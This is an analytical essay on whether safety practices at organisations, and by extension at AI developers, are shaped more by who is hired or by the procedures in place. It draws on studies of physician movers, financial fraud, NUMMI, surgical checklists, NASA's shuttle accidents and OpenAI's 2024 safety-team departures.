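Suppose that testers at one AI developer ask for a delay in 80% of doubtful launches, while testers at a rival do so in 20%. The rival may have hired less cautious people, or its working conditions may make anyone less cautious. Surveying both companies cannot separate these explanations, but tracking a tester who moves from the first to the second can help. If she still asks for a delay 80% of the time, she has kept her earlier level of caution. If her rate drops to 20%, the workplace determines how often she asks. If it drops to 40%, she has moved two-thirds of the way to the rival's rate, because (80 − 40) / (80 − 20) = 2/3.

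Economists call this a "mover" design. It can mislead if people choose workplaces that already suit them. A tester who is losing patience with delays may look for a job at a faster company, in which case her change of attitude caused the move. Researchers therefore check how movers behaved in the years before they left. If those who went to faster companies had behaved like their colleagues, this kind of sorting is less likely. The results can also mislead if something else relevant changed at the same time, such as a promotion that gave the tester more to lose.

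Even a well-run mover study doesn't separate the influence of colleagues from that of equipment and procedures. A newcomer who adopts the local pattern may be following the release process or copying her colleagues. A strong workplace effect therefore doesn't show that a norm would survive if the company replaced everyone at once.

### Cardiologists who move to another region

After a heart attack, a cardiologist can thread a thin tube into the patient's coronary arteries within the first two days to find the blockage, or try drugs first and wait. American regions differ widely in how often doctors choose the early procedure, even for similar patients. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, Molitor (2016) used records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to follow 19,945 cardiologists between 1998 and 2012, of whom 3,089 moved between regions. For each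 mover, he calculated how much the rate of early procedures differed between the old and new regions, leaving out the mover's own patients.

Before they moved, doctors who went to regions with higher rates of the procedure treated patients much as their colleagues did. In the first year after the move, their own rates rose by about two-thirds of the difference between the regions. A doctor who went from a region with a rate of 40% to one with a rate of 55% would raise his own rate by about 10 percentage points. Molitor found no further change over the next several years. When Molitor compared hospitals instead of regions, the share was closer to four-fifths.

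He tested several other explanations. A doctor can't perform the procedure in a hospital without the equipment, but the results changed little when he looked only at hospitals that had it. Another specialist might have made the decision, but the results also held on days when only one cardiologist was admitting patients. Doctors who had ended up in the same hospital still differed by about 17% of the gap between the regions they had come from, so he estimates that doctors conform by at most about 83%.

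The speed of the change is hard to explain with theories of gradual learning. In one such theory, doctors learn a local "school of thought" during training and revise it as they see what their new colleagues do. If so, doctors who move should drift towards the local pattern over several years, and older doctors should drift less. Yet doctors who moved more than eight years after finishing their training adapted about as much as those who moved earlier. Hodgson's account of habit also implies some delay, because changing a person's preferences takes repetition. An immediate change looks more like compliance with whatever the new hospital makes easy or expects. The remaining third may reflect the doctor's beliefs or training, but Medicare's records contain only treatments, so nobody can check what the movers thought of them.

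Doctors who moved to a hospital with a lower rate of the early procedure changed less than those who moved to one with a higher rate. By analogy, a tester from a thorough company might keep running her extra tests at a hasty one. But the early procedure is the bolder treatment, so the finding could instead mean that people are reluctant to give up bold habits.

Molitor concludes that the environment explains 60% to 80% of the differences between regions. That figure doesn't apply to differences between individual doctors. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* cites research by Epstein and Nicholson that found caesarean rates varied twice as much within regions as between them. Two doctors in the same town can differ a great deal, and the environment they share can't explain the difference.

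Fadlon and Van Parys, in *Primary Care Physician Practice Styles and Patient Care*, studied the opposite change, in which the patients stay and the doctor leaves. They compared Medicare patients who switched to doctors with different styles after their primary care doctor moved away or retired. The doctors had large effects on how much care their patients received. This change is closer to a company replacing a head of testing who has resigned. Primary care doctors probably also have more freedom than a cardiologist in a busy hospital, so the large effects would fit Hodgson's view that personality matters more where rules and colleagues leave more room for it.

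Cardiologists see many heart attacks, so a newcomer soon learns what is normal there. At an AI developer, a recruit has no local pattern to adopt when a model has an untested ability, so the dispositions she brought with her probably count for more than a third, though nobody has measured this.

### Advisers who get new colleagues in a merger

The cardiologists' surroundings changed all at once, so Molitor could not say how much of the effect came from their new colleagues. Research on dishonest financial advisers comes closer to isolating the influence of colleagues. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) report in *Is Fraud Contagious?* that regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont, a firm with a reputation for fraud, from the industry, and many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere. Their new co-workers soon began to commit similar frauds.

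The firms willing to hire someone from Stratton Oakmont may already have been full of people inclined to cheat, so the newcomers may not have corrupted their colleagues. In the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*, Gerken says it is usually hard to separate contagion from "birds of a feather". He and his colleagues studied mergers to get around this problem, because an ordinary adviser does not choose which firm her employer merges with, or who works there.

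But a merger also changes the rules. The combined firm may supervise its staff more closely. Yimfor and Tookes discuss this possible benefit in *Misconduct Synergies from Mergers*. The published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* (2018) therefore compares branches of the same firm. Suppose a firm with offices in Tampa and Orlando merges with another. One of the new colleagues in Tampa has a record of misconduct, while those in Orlando all have clean records. Both offices now have the same owners and compliance manual, so if misconduct rises more in Tampa, the manual cannot explain the difference.

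Advisers became 37% more likely to commit misconduct when their new co-workers had a history of it. In the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork*, the researchers say that even honest employees were affected, and that bad behaviour seems easier to learn from co-workers than good behaviour. In an earlier version of the study, Dimmock and colleagues found a stronger effect among demographically similar co-workers. This agrees with the laboratory finding that groups adopt a newcomer's routine more readily when they see the newcomer as one of themselves.

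The merger study is the clearest field evidence here that a change in staff can change how existing employees behave. Some of what looks like socialisation therefore begins with hiring. If an AI developer recruits an engineer who routinely skips tests, the colleagues around her may learn to skip them too. If good habits spread less easily than bad ones, hiring one careful engineer will not offset the effect of hiring a careless one.

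The figure may well be different at an AI developer. An adviser who sells a client an unsuitable investment earns money from it, so a dishonest colleague may be teaching her a way to profit. Skipping a test saves time, which is a smaller temptation unless a bonus depends on the launch date. Advisers also have public disciplinary records, and according to Yimfor and Tookes, earlier research found that 7% of them had a record of misconduct. People who have cut corners in testing a model have no such public record, so researchers and recruiters cannot easily identify them. Part of the measured increase might also have come from better detection, if supervisors watched a branch more closely after someone with a record joined it.

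### Windscreen fitters and a new pay scheme

A change of procedure can also alter who works at a company. In 1994 and 1995 Safelite Glass Corporation, an American company that replaces car windscreens, gradually moved its fitters from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, derived predictions about the effects of such a change and tested them against the company's data.

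Under the hourly wage, a fitter had to meet a minimum standard but gained nothing by exceeding it. Under the new scheme, Safelite guaranteed roughly the old wage and paid more to anyone whose pay per windscreen added up to more than that. Suppose the guarantee is $100 a day and the rate is $30 per windscreen. Someone who fits three earns $100 under either scheme, so he has no new reason to hurry or to leave. Someone who could fit five can now earn $150, so she has a reason to work harder and to stay, and fast fitters at other companies have a reason to apply. Lazear therefore expected fitters' average ability and effort to rise, and their output to vary more from one fitter to another.

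Output per worker rose by 36% in the 1996 version of the study. Comparing the same fitters' output before and after the change helps divide this gain, because it gives the stayers' part of the accounting formula for a growing company. Lazear attributed more than half of the gain to the average worker producing more, and some of the rest to keeping and hiring the most productive fitters. The published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear 2000), put the total at 44%. The MIT Sloan School of Management's teaching slides, *Safelight Autoglass*, round this to 40% and divide it equally between the same workers producing more and better workers joining.

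Somebody who saw only the company's total output would have credited the whole gain to harder work. People can easily make the same mistake about a safety procedure. If a developer's launches become more careful after it introduces a strict release process, part of the improvement may come from changes in who left and who applied. Tying bonuses to launch dates would make launches less careful, both by making some testers hurry and by driving others out.

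The equal split at Safelite can't be assumed to hold elsewhere. Effort can respond to a new pay scheme within weeks, while a workforce changes only as fast as people come and go, so the selection part should appear sooner at a company with high turnover. New managers had also arrived at Safelite shortly before the change. The company introduced the scheme gradually, which gave Lazear some protection against confusing their influence with the scheme's. A researcher would not have that protection when studying an AI developer that changed its leadership and its procedures in the same month.

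Safelite could also check the quality of the work it paid for. According to Living Economics, a computer system linked every job to its installer, who had to repair bad work at his own expense. A customer notices a leaking windscreen the next time it rains. A danger that a tester overlooks in an AI model can stay hidden much longer, and by the time it appears, several teams will have worked on the model. A developer that paid testers for each completed test would probably get more tests, but could not be sure they were good.

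### Personality and safety climate compared

None of those studies measured safety directly. Industrial psychologists have done so for decades, mostly by giving workers questionnaires and relating the answers to how safely they work and how often they have accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, combined the results of many such studies. It compared features of the person, such as personality, knowledge and motivation, with features of the situation, such as leadership and "safety climate" (workers' perception of how much their organisation values safety).

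The strongest predictors of safe behaviour were knowledge of safety and motivation to work safely, with correlations of about 0.6 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Safety climate was close behind, at about 0.5. The strongest predictor of accidents and injuries was the climate shared by a whole work group. Its correlation was about −0.4, meaning that groups with a better climate tended to have fewer accidents.

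Personal factors correlate more strongly with safety behaviour, and situational factors with accidents, but these correlations do not cleanly separate the person from the workplace. A company can teach someone how to handle a dangerous chemical, and a good supervisor can make her want to handle it properly. If workers gained their knowledge and motivation this way, the large "personal" correlations are partly results of socialisation. Climate is just as ambiguous, because a group may share a concern for safety only because a manager hired people who already had it.

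Stable personality traits are a better test of disposition. *A Meta-Analysis of Personality and Workplace Safety* (Beus, Dhanani and McCord, 2015) compared them directly with workers' perceptions of climate. Climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safety behaviour, but agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism each accounted for some as well. Agreeable people, who tend to be considerate and cooperative, were less likely to behave unsafely. An employer that selected only for personality would therefore address a smaller, though not negligible, part of the problem.

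These are correlations, and some are probably too high. When the same worker describes the climate and her own behaviour on one questionnaire, a good mood or a wish to please can raise both answers. Causation can also run in reverse, since a group that has just had an accident may conclude that its managers don't care about safety.

The hazards also differ. A scaffolder who ignores a rule may fall, and construction accidents are common enough for researchers to count and for workers to learn from. Staff at an AI developer may never have seen an example of the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. Knowing the safety rules should help them less when no one is sure which rules are right, and their motivation has to come mostly from concern for strangers. Agreeableness could therefore matter more than it does on a building site, but nobody has tested this with people who train or test AI models.

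### When procedures make turnover less harmful

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, examined 48 months of staff records from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The chain gave all its stores the same procedures, but managers differed in how strictly they enforced them. Higher turnover did considerable harm in stores whose managers tolerated deviations, but no measurable harm in stores whose managers were strict.

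This result agrees with the laboratory comparison of structured and unstructured groups, and it holds for real employees over four years. Every store had the manual, so the protection came from enforcing it.

Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks. At an AI developer, this includes running established tests, recording the results and controlling who can copy a model. Strict procedures could make these activities fairly robust to turnover, but the conclusion does not extend to deciding what to test when a model can do something new. Like the laboratory comparison, the study measured performance rather than approval, so it shows that conduct can survive turnover but does not establish that a norm can.

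Strict managers may have differed from lax ones in other ways, such as being better at choosing or training recruits. Ton and Huckman did not assign managers to stores at random, and a chain could not easily have allowed it.

### When new procedures cause turnover

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley, which resemble AI developers more closely than shops do. They asked founders what model they had in mind when they started the company and asked current chief executives the same about the present. They sorted the answers by three choices:

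- what was supposed to attach staff to the firm: a family feeling, interesting work or money;
- whether the firm chose recruits for their skills, their long-term potential or how well they fitted in;
- whether control came from colleagues, professional standards, formal procedures or the boss in person.

In a "star" firm, for example, the founder hired people of exceptional promise, gave them challenging work and trusted their professional standards. Baron and colleagues compare this model to academic science. A "bureaucracy" also offered challenging work, but it hired for specific skills and relied on formal procedures. A founder's model thus covers both hiring and routines.

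In the 101 firms with usable turnover figures for 1991 to 1995, an average of 13% of staff left each year. Turnover was higher in firms that had changed more of the three choices since their founding. The coefficients of the researchers' simplest equation give a predicted turnover of about 7% a year in a firm that changed nothing and about 21% in a firm that changed all three. If those rates continued for four years, about 76% of the original staff would remain in the first firm and 39% in the second. Baron and colleagues give the difference in annual turnover as 3.92 points, but they squared the effect of the change without first adding the equation's constant.

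Long-serving staff seem to have been the ones who left. Baron and colleagues didn't know who had resigned, but they knew how long the remaining employees had been there. For each choice that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, after they allowed for the firm's age, size and recent turnover. The share with six months or less was about 5.1 points higher. They take this as a sign of "old guard disenchantment", meaning that people who had joined under the founder's model resented its disappearance more than recent recruits did.

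Employee turnover was higher in years when a firm changed its chief executive, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once Baron and colleagues accounted for changes in the firm's organizational model. This resembles the gypsum plant, where workers accepted five changes of manager with little conflict but resisted the sixth, which came with new rules.

The effect also depended on which model a firm adopted. Turnover generally rose when a firm moved to a bureaucratic model or to one that relied on the boss's personal control. But firms that had always been bureaucratic did not lose more people than other firms that kept their original model. One founder, whose firm had low turnover, wrote an employee handbook in the firm's first year, as her first task as chief executive, and set up systems fit for a much larger company. People who join a company with strict procedures have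 presumably accepted them, while people who joined for the freedom feel that the company has broken a promise when it introduces them.

This suggests that an AI developer can introduce formal safety steps more easily when it is small, before it has hired hundreds of researchers who expect to decide for themselves. The advantage may come partly from selection. Baron and colleagues suspect that bureaucratic founders planned for growth and hired people better suited to a large organisation. A founder who wrote the same handbook but hired people who disliked rules might not have had the same advantage.

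The evidence on cause and effect is weaker than in the studies of cardiologists and advisers. Baron and colleagues could not tell when firms changed their models, so some firms may have done so because staff were already leaving. They argue against this partly because no interviewee mentioned it. They also relied on founders' memories of their intentions years earlier. The two shifts that raised turnover most, from the star model to bureaucracy and from a mixed model to the boss's personal control, each occurred at only one firm.

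Who leaves over a new safety procedure probably depends on what the company was like before. If its early staff valued speed, a strict release process might drive out the people most likely to ignore it. If they were cautious researchers used to settling safety questions among themselves, they could see the same process as an insult or a box-ticking exercise, and the company would lose the objectors it most needed. Ton and Huckman's results suggest that later departures would then do less harm, provided that managers enforced the process and the dangers stayed much the same. Neither study followed a company through both the initial departures and the later ones.

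## Case studies from factories, spaceflight, hospitals and government

The Silicon Valley firms that Baron and colleagues studied lost staff when they changed how they worked, so their staff and routines changed together. In some well-known cases, mainly one of the two changed. A car plant, an oil company and hundreds of operating theatres kept most of their staff and gave them new procedures. At NASA and a government agency, the people changed but the rules or habits stayed.

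### The old workforce at a new car plant

General Motors closed its car assembly plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. Many people thought the plant had the worst workforce in the company, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute, which describes wildcat strikes and sabotage. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports absenteeism of about 25%, and more than 700 unresolved grievances at the closure. In 1984 the plant reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture of GM and Toyota in which Toyota ran the factory.

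NUMMI hired about 2,200 hourly workers over 20 months. About 85% of them had worked at the old plant, including all the union's leaders. Adler, Goldoftas and Levine (1997) report in *Stability and Change at NUMMI* that when production began in December 1984, former GM employees made up 99% of production workers and 75% of workers in the skilled trades.

Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Consumers and GM's auditors placed its main product, the Chevrolet Nova, in the top category for quality. Absence averaged 2.5% over the first four years, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in that time. The new recruits can't account for the low absence, because even if none of them had ever missed a day, absence among the rehired workers would have averaged only about 2.9%.

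Their work had changed a great deal. In traditional GM factories, workers were not allowed to stop the assembly line. At NUMMI, anyone who noticed a problem could pull a cord to call the team leader, and the line stopped if they couldn't solve the problem within 60 seconds. Toyota's managers had argued about installing the cord, because some wondered whether Americans would pull it just to get a rest.

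The old plant also had 82 industrial engineers who decided how workers should do each job. NUMMI had none, so its teams worked out the best sequence of movements themselves and agreed it with the other shift and neighbouring teams. Everyone then had to follow it to the second until the team revised it. This was more regimented than anything at the old plant, yet Adler found that even the system's critics generally favoured it and objected mainly to flaws in how managers ran it. He thinks this was partly because workers helped write the rules.

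Management did change some things about personnel:

- Toyota sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators, who stayed for three to five years. GM picked its 16 managers for qualities such as honesty, humility and the ability to listen.
- Every applicant, from assembly worker to manager, had to pass a three-day assessment with interviews, written tests and simulated production work.
- The first 450 team and group leaders trained for three weeks at a Toyota plant in Japan. Production workers received more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, while a typical American car worker was lucky to get 40 in a year.
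- The company promised not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened its survival. When sales fell in 1987 and it had 264 more workers than it needed, it put them on training and improvement projects.

The last promise made the new routines safer to follow, because a worker who suggested a faster way to fit a door knew she would not be putting a colleague out of work.

The 85% figure also doesn't show some selection, because it describes NUMMI's workforce and not GM's. GM laid off 5,700 people when it closed the plant, and NUMMI rehired about 1,870, or one in three. About 2,500 had taken jobs at other GM plants, many in the Midwest. NUMMI sent application forms to 5,300 former employees, and 3,200 returned them. Adler and colleagues say NUMMI rehired almost everyone who applied, because the union threatened to take refusals to arbitration. If so, more than 1,000 people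 must have returned the form and then dropped out.

The company quite likely ended up with somewhat more reliable workers from the old plant, but it is hard to believe that this explains the whole fall in absence. The rehired third would have had to be absent only 2.5% of the time at the old plant, and everyone else about 36%, yet the rehired group included the leaders of a famously militant union branch. Only individual attendance records from both periods could rule this explanation out.

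The returning workers had also spent two years without their old jobs, in an area where several other large employers had closed. Some may have turned up every day because they were afraid of losing a good wage again, like Hodgson's driver who slows down for the police. GM later tried similar methods at its Van Nuys plant in southern California, where the staff had not been through a closure and the managers were GM's own. Frank Langfitt's radio documentary *NUMMI* (2010) describes how workers and managers there resisted the changes. GM closed that plant too, in 1992.

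In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, a critic of the claims made for NUMMI compares it with a Volvo plant in Sweden and argues that the design of the car, the precision of the parts and the share of capacity in use all affect how productive workers appear. The first two factors also complicate the comparison with the old Fremont plant, because the Nova was a version of Toyota's Corolla, and workers can build a car faster and with fewer faults if its parts fit together easily.

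NUMMI is strong evidence against the idea that a workforce with a bad record needs replacing, though Adler accepts that a single case can't prove or disprove a theory. The cord that let workers stop the assembly line may be the hardest part to reproduce at an AI developer, because stopping a launch can cause a delay of weeks rather than minutes.

### Surgical checklists

Most hospitals can't retrain their staff as thoroughly as NUMMI did, but any of them can adopt a checklist. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three stages, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges. They also tell one another their names and roles, so that a nurse who later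 needs to object has already spoken once.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the serious complication rate from 11% to 7%. The two periods were only months apart, so staff turnover can hardly have caused the improvement.

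Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. Each period covered more than 100,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Yet hospitals reported using the checklist in well over 90% of operations.

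Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. But if the death rate had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, it would have dropped from 0.71% to about 0.38%, and a study of that size would almost certainly have detected the change. The results are compatible with a reduction in the death rate of up to about a fifth.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in the editorial *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that many teams had probably ticked the boxes without doing what the items called for. Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance, and ticking a box is quicker than having the discussion it calls for. Even in the eight hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, where researchers were present to help, teams carried out all six of the measured safety steps in only 57% of operations, up from 34%.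 If Ontario's hospitals had much less help, their real use of the checklist could have been far below the reported figure.

The first study may also have overstated the benefit. Its hospitals had agreed to take part, it had no comparison group, and staff tend to be more careful when they know researchers are watching. And three months may have been too short for Ontario's teams to form new habits.

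Research on training supports Leape's explanation to some extent. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, studied American hospitals for military veterans. The programme taught surgical teams to hold briefings guided by a checklist and to challenge one another when they saw a risk. Deaths fell by 18% in the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% in 34 that were still waiting for it. The order of training was not random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

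The training may work by overcoming hierarchy. A study of heart surgery by Amy Edmondson and colleagues found that teams successfully adopted a new technique where surgeons deliberately changed how the team communicated, but not where surgeons kept acting as captain of the ship. A nurse under such a surgeon can read out every item on a checklist and still feel unable to say that the antibiotics are missing.

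Ontario's rule required hospitals to publish something easy to count. If a law requires AI developers to confirm that they ran a test before a launch, nearly all will soon be able to do so. It is much harder to report whether a worrying result would delay the launch.

### A borrowed routine at an oil company

In *Cultural molding, shielding and shoring at Oilco*, Bertels, Howard-Grenville and Pek studied how a formal routine was put into practice at a Canadian oil producer they call "Oilco". They drew on five years of interviews, observation and records. The company had been a pioneer in the oil sands, and its employees admired hands-on people who got the oil out of the ground. After one of its sites failed to comply with regulations, its leaders adopted a routine that other companies used. The routine centred on a database that listed every legal obligation and the tasks staff had to complete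 to meet it.

The old culture affected the routine before anyone had performed it. As managers set up the database and decided what to expect of employees, they drew on familiar ways of getting things done. Bertels and colleagues call this "molding". Oilco wanted to be as systematic as the competitors it admired, but people at the company realised early on that they were going to cut some corners, according to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School.

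Once the routine was running, many employees worked around the steps that slowed them down. Some then did extra work to hide this, so that colleagues could get on with the next step and nobody would look too closely. Bertels and colleagues call this "shielding". Other employees tried to follow the routine but depended on people who didn't, so they made up for it by working harder on the steps they could control. Howard-Grenville compares this "shoring" to visibly holding up a wall that is crumbling behind you.

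Shielding is the more serious problem for an outside inspector. A tester at an AI developer might skip a tedious test and copy last month's result into the report so that the launch team can carry on. The records would be complete, and the launch team would have no reason to complain. Someone shoring up the process might instead write an unusually thorough summary of the tests that did take place. Both people are working harder than they would if they ignored the procedure, so effort alone doesn't show that people have accepted a norm.

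Howard-Grenville doesn't think workarounds are always bad, since some paperwork is pointless and organisations often keep running because people bend the rules. But the employee who decides which step is pointless may not know why it is there.

One Oilco site did better than the others. Its senior manager used another part of the culture, a strong respect for hierarchy. He praised good work, punished sloppy work and set an example, and his employees followed the routine more closely. This agrees with Ton and Huckman's finding about strict shop managers. Bertels and colleagues cite similar evidence from franchises, where employees quickly stopped following even simple routines if managers did not reinforce them. Oilco's best result therefore depended on one person, and if he moved to another site, the workarounds might return unless his replacement did the same.

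Making people follow a practice can partly change their attitudes. 3M, a manufacturer that prided itself on chance discoveries, made its staff use Six Sigma, a strict quality-control method. After long exposure, they came to accept some of it as compatible with their culture but rejected the parts that challenged their deepest values. Hodgson's account predicts the acceptance, but the rejection looks more like the response of Archer's engineer, who thinks about a rule and decides against it.

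Oilco's executives had hoped that the routine would make the whole culture less reactive. Kroll and colleagues warn against this way of thinking, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system that can be installed to perform a function. They see a culture as a set of meanings and practices that has a history and includes differences in power. It influences which safety actions people can imagine and regard as legitimate, but it doesn't carry them out.

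Deliberate change can still work. Kroll and colleagues accept that some team training can substantially improve safety, and NUMMI's managers changed a notoriously bad workplace within two years. But they changed the work, training, job security and supervisors together, and kept those changes in place for years. Oilco's leaders imported one routine while employees were still praised for getting things done.

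### How NASA came to accept damaged parts

Unlike these organisations, NASA faced a hazard as rare and severe as the ones that worry AI developers. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters came to regard damage to these rings as acceptable, a process she calls the "normalisation of deviance".

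It began with the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and then repeated itself:

1. A ring came back from a flight eroded by hot gas. The design did not allow for any erosion, so engineers treated it as a sign of danger.
2. They investigated, found a plausible cause and calculated how bad the erosion could get. Tests suggested that the ring would still seal with a deeper cut than that.
3. Managers reviewed the analysis and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to show that they had been right.
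4. Engineers now expected some erosion. They compared the next damaged ring with what earlier flights had survived, and no longer with a design in which rings did not erode at all.
5. When a later flight brought back worse damage, they analysed that in turn, and the limit of what they accepted moved outwards.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, objected to the reasoning in the fourth step. Gas had eroded one ring a third of the way to the point where tests showed it would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that the rings were not designed to erode, so a ring that eroded at all had no safety factor, just as a bridge has none if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load.

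Vaughan concluded that NASA's people mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews, recorded their reasons and sent the decisions up the hierarchy. The standard shifted gradually among conscientious people, so NASA did not need to replace cautious engineers with reckless ones. Managers approved each step, and small differences between performances of the routine added up to a radical change, which Geiger and Schröder doubted was possible.

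The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53 °F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. By then everyone regarded flying with some erosion as normal, so the engineers in effect had to prove that this launch would be unsafe. Kroll and colleagues treat the case as an example of the limits of dissent, because NASA and Thiokol heard the warning but the engineers had no power to stop the launch.

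On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The design did not allow for foam strikes either, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. NASA had come to see foam damage mainly as something to repair between flights. A large piece had struck a booster only four months earlier, and the shuttles kept flying. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

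The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that, 17 years after *Challenger*, NASA had returned to practices from that time, including too little concern about unexpected equipment behaviour, a safety organisation that stayed silent, and pressure to keep to the schedule. The shuttle programme had cut its workforce heavily in the 1990s and passed much of the work to a contractor, so many of the people involved were new. The board criticised investigations that blame a broken part and a few individuals, because organisations then repair the part, replace or retrain the individuals, and believe they have solved the problem.

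The board said the bad habit had "returned", which suggests that NASA became more careful after 1986 and then relaxed. If so, similar pressures could have produced the habit twice, without NASA's routines preserving it through a change of staff as in Zucker's experiment with the Light Operator. The safety office that NASA set up at its headquarters after *Challenger* didn't remove those pressures, because safety staff at its centres still depended for their budgets on the programmes they were supposed to check. Turnover may have made things worse, if the people who left were the ones who remembered why unexplained damage mattered.

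Vaughan worked for the board as a researcher and helped write the chapter that compares the accidents, so the comparison is also not fully independent of her theory. The evidence about the foam doesn't depend on that theory, but another sociologist might have stressed the differences between the accidents.

### A rule that new staff made real

Recruitment can change an organisation's habits, even though old habits sometimes return where many of the staff are new. The best-known example is in András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a study over several years of a post-communist government agency where staff at first followed a formal procedure only for show. As more people who believed in the procedure joined, the agency began to follow it in earnest.

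The written procedure helped even though it had sat unused, because the newcomers could appeal to it. It is easier to ask colleagues to follow an existing rule than to persuade them to adopt a new one. A safety framework that a developer publishes mainly to reassure legislators could have a similar effect. Somebody has to write the tests it mentions, and some applicants for that job are likely to take it seriously. An insincere framework might therefore be less harmful in the long run than no framework, provided that the company hires such people and they stay.

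Tilcsik's newcomers at the agency arrived with a view that conflicted with local practice, unlike most newcomers at NASA. As far as anyone knows, engineers who joined the shuttle programme in the 1990s were not already convinced that loose foam was dangerous, and they learned what was normal from the people already there. The contrast fits the models and experiments, in which turnover weakens a norm or leaves it unchanged unless recruits have a particular leaning and keep it.

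A case study of one agency can't show how often this happens. The country was also changing, as were ideas about how officials should behave, so veterans may have had their own reasons to take the procedure more seriously. The agency also wasn't handling a physical hazard or racing a competitor. At an AI developer, colleagues might agree with a supporter of the rule in principle and still want to launch on schedule.

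### How the cases were chosen

Researchers studied the Fremont plant because it was famous for its success, and investigators examined NASA because it had lost a shuttle. Few books describe factories where new managers and routines changed nothing, or engineers who accepted a recurring fault that never hurt anyone.

Suppose that 60 of 100 hazardous organisations have come to accept some recurring anomaly, and that three of the 100 have a disaster. If investigators study those three and find an accepted anomaly in two of them, that is roughly what they would see if accepting anomalies made no difference. To estimate the danger, they would have to examine the other 97 just as closely. In NASA's case, the engineering evidence makes it very hard to believe that the accepted damage was harmless, but we can't tell from that case how often the same habit leads to a disaster elsewhere.

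The opposite problem affects research on "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work but have good safety records. Kroll and colleagues report that such organisations tend to pay attention to small irregularities, value maintenance, and investigate failures to improve the system. Some organisations with worse safety records may do the same but have been less lucky.

Several of the cases also rely on accounts people gave after they knew the outcome. A manager at NUMMI who credits the promise of no lay-offs may be right, but he can't know what would have happened without it. The Ontario study has neither weakness, because Urbach and colleagues did not choose hospitals for their results and counted deaths from administrative records. But they could say very little about what the surgeons and nurses in those 101 hospitals did when somebody read out the checklist.

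## Departures, hiring and dismissals at AI developers, 2024–2026

Adler and his colleagues knew how many of NUMMI's workers had come from the old plant. AI developers don't publish comparable figures, so outsiders have to use resignation letters, company statements and news reports to work out who joined and who left. Most of these sources concern OpenAI.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, and the company disbanded the "superalignment" team they had led. The team worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed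 to doing it.

Leike criticised the company's priorities and ways of working but did not call his colleagues careless. He wanted "cultural change", according to The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024), and told the remaining staff that they could bring it about. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) notes that Sutskever did not publicly blame his departure on a dispute over safety. He soon founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will develop safe superintelligence and, at least at first, avoid the distraction of commercial products.

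Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in spring 2024, estimated that about half of its "AGI safety" researchers had left by August, reducing their number from about 30 to 16 (Fortune, 2024). These researchers worked on preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Kokotajlo thought those who left had given up one by one, without coordinating.

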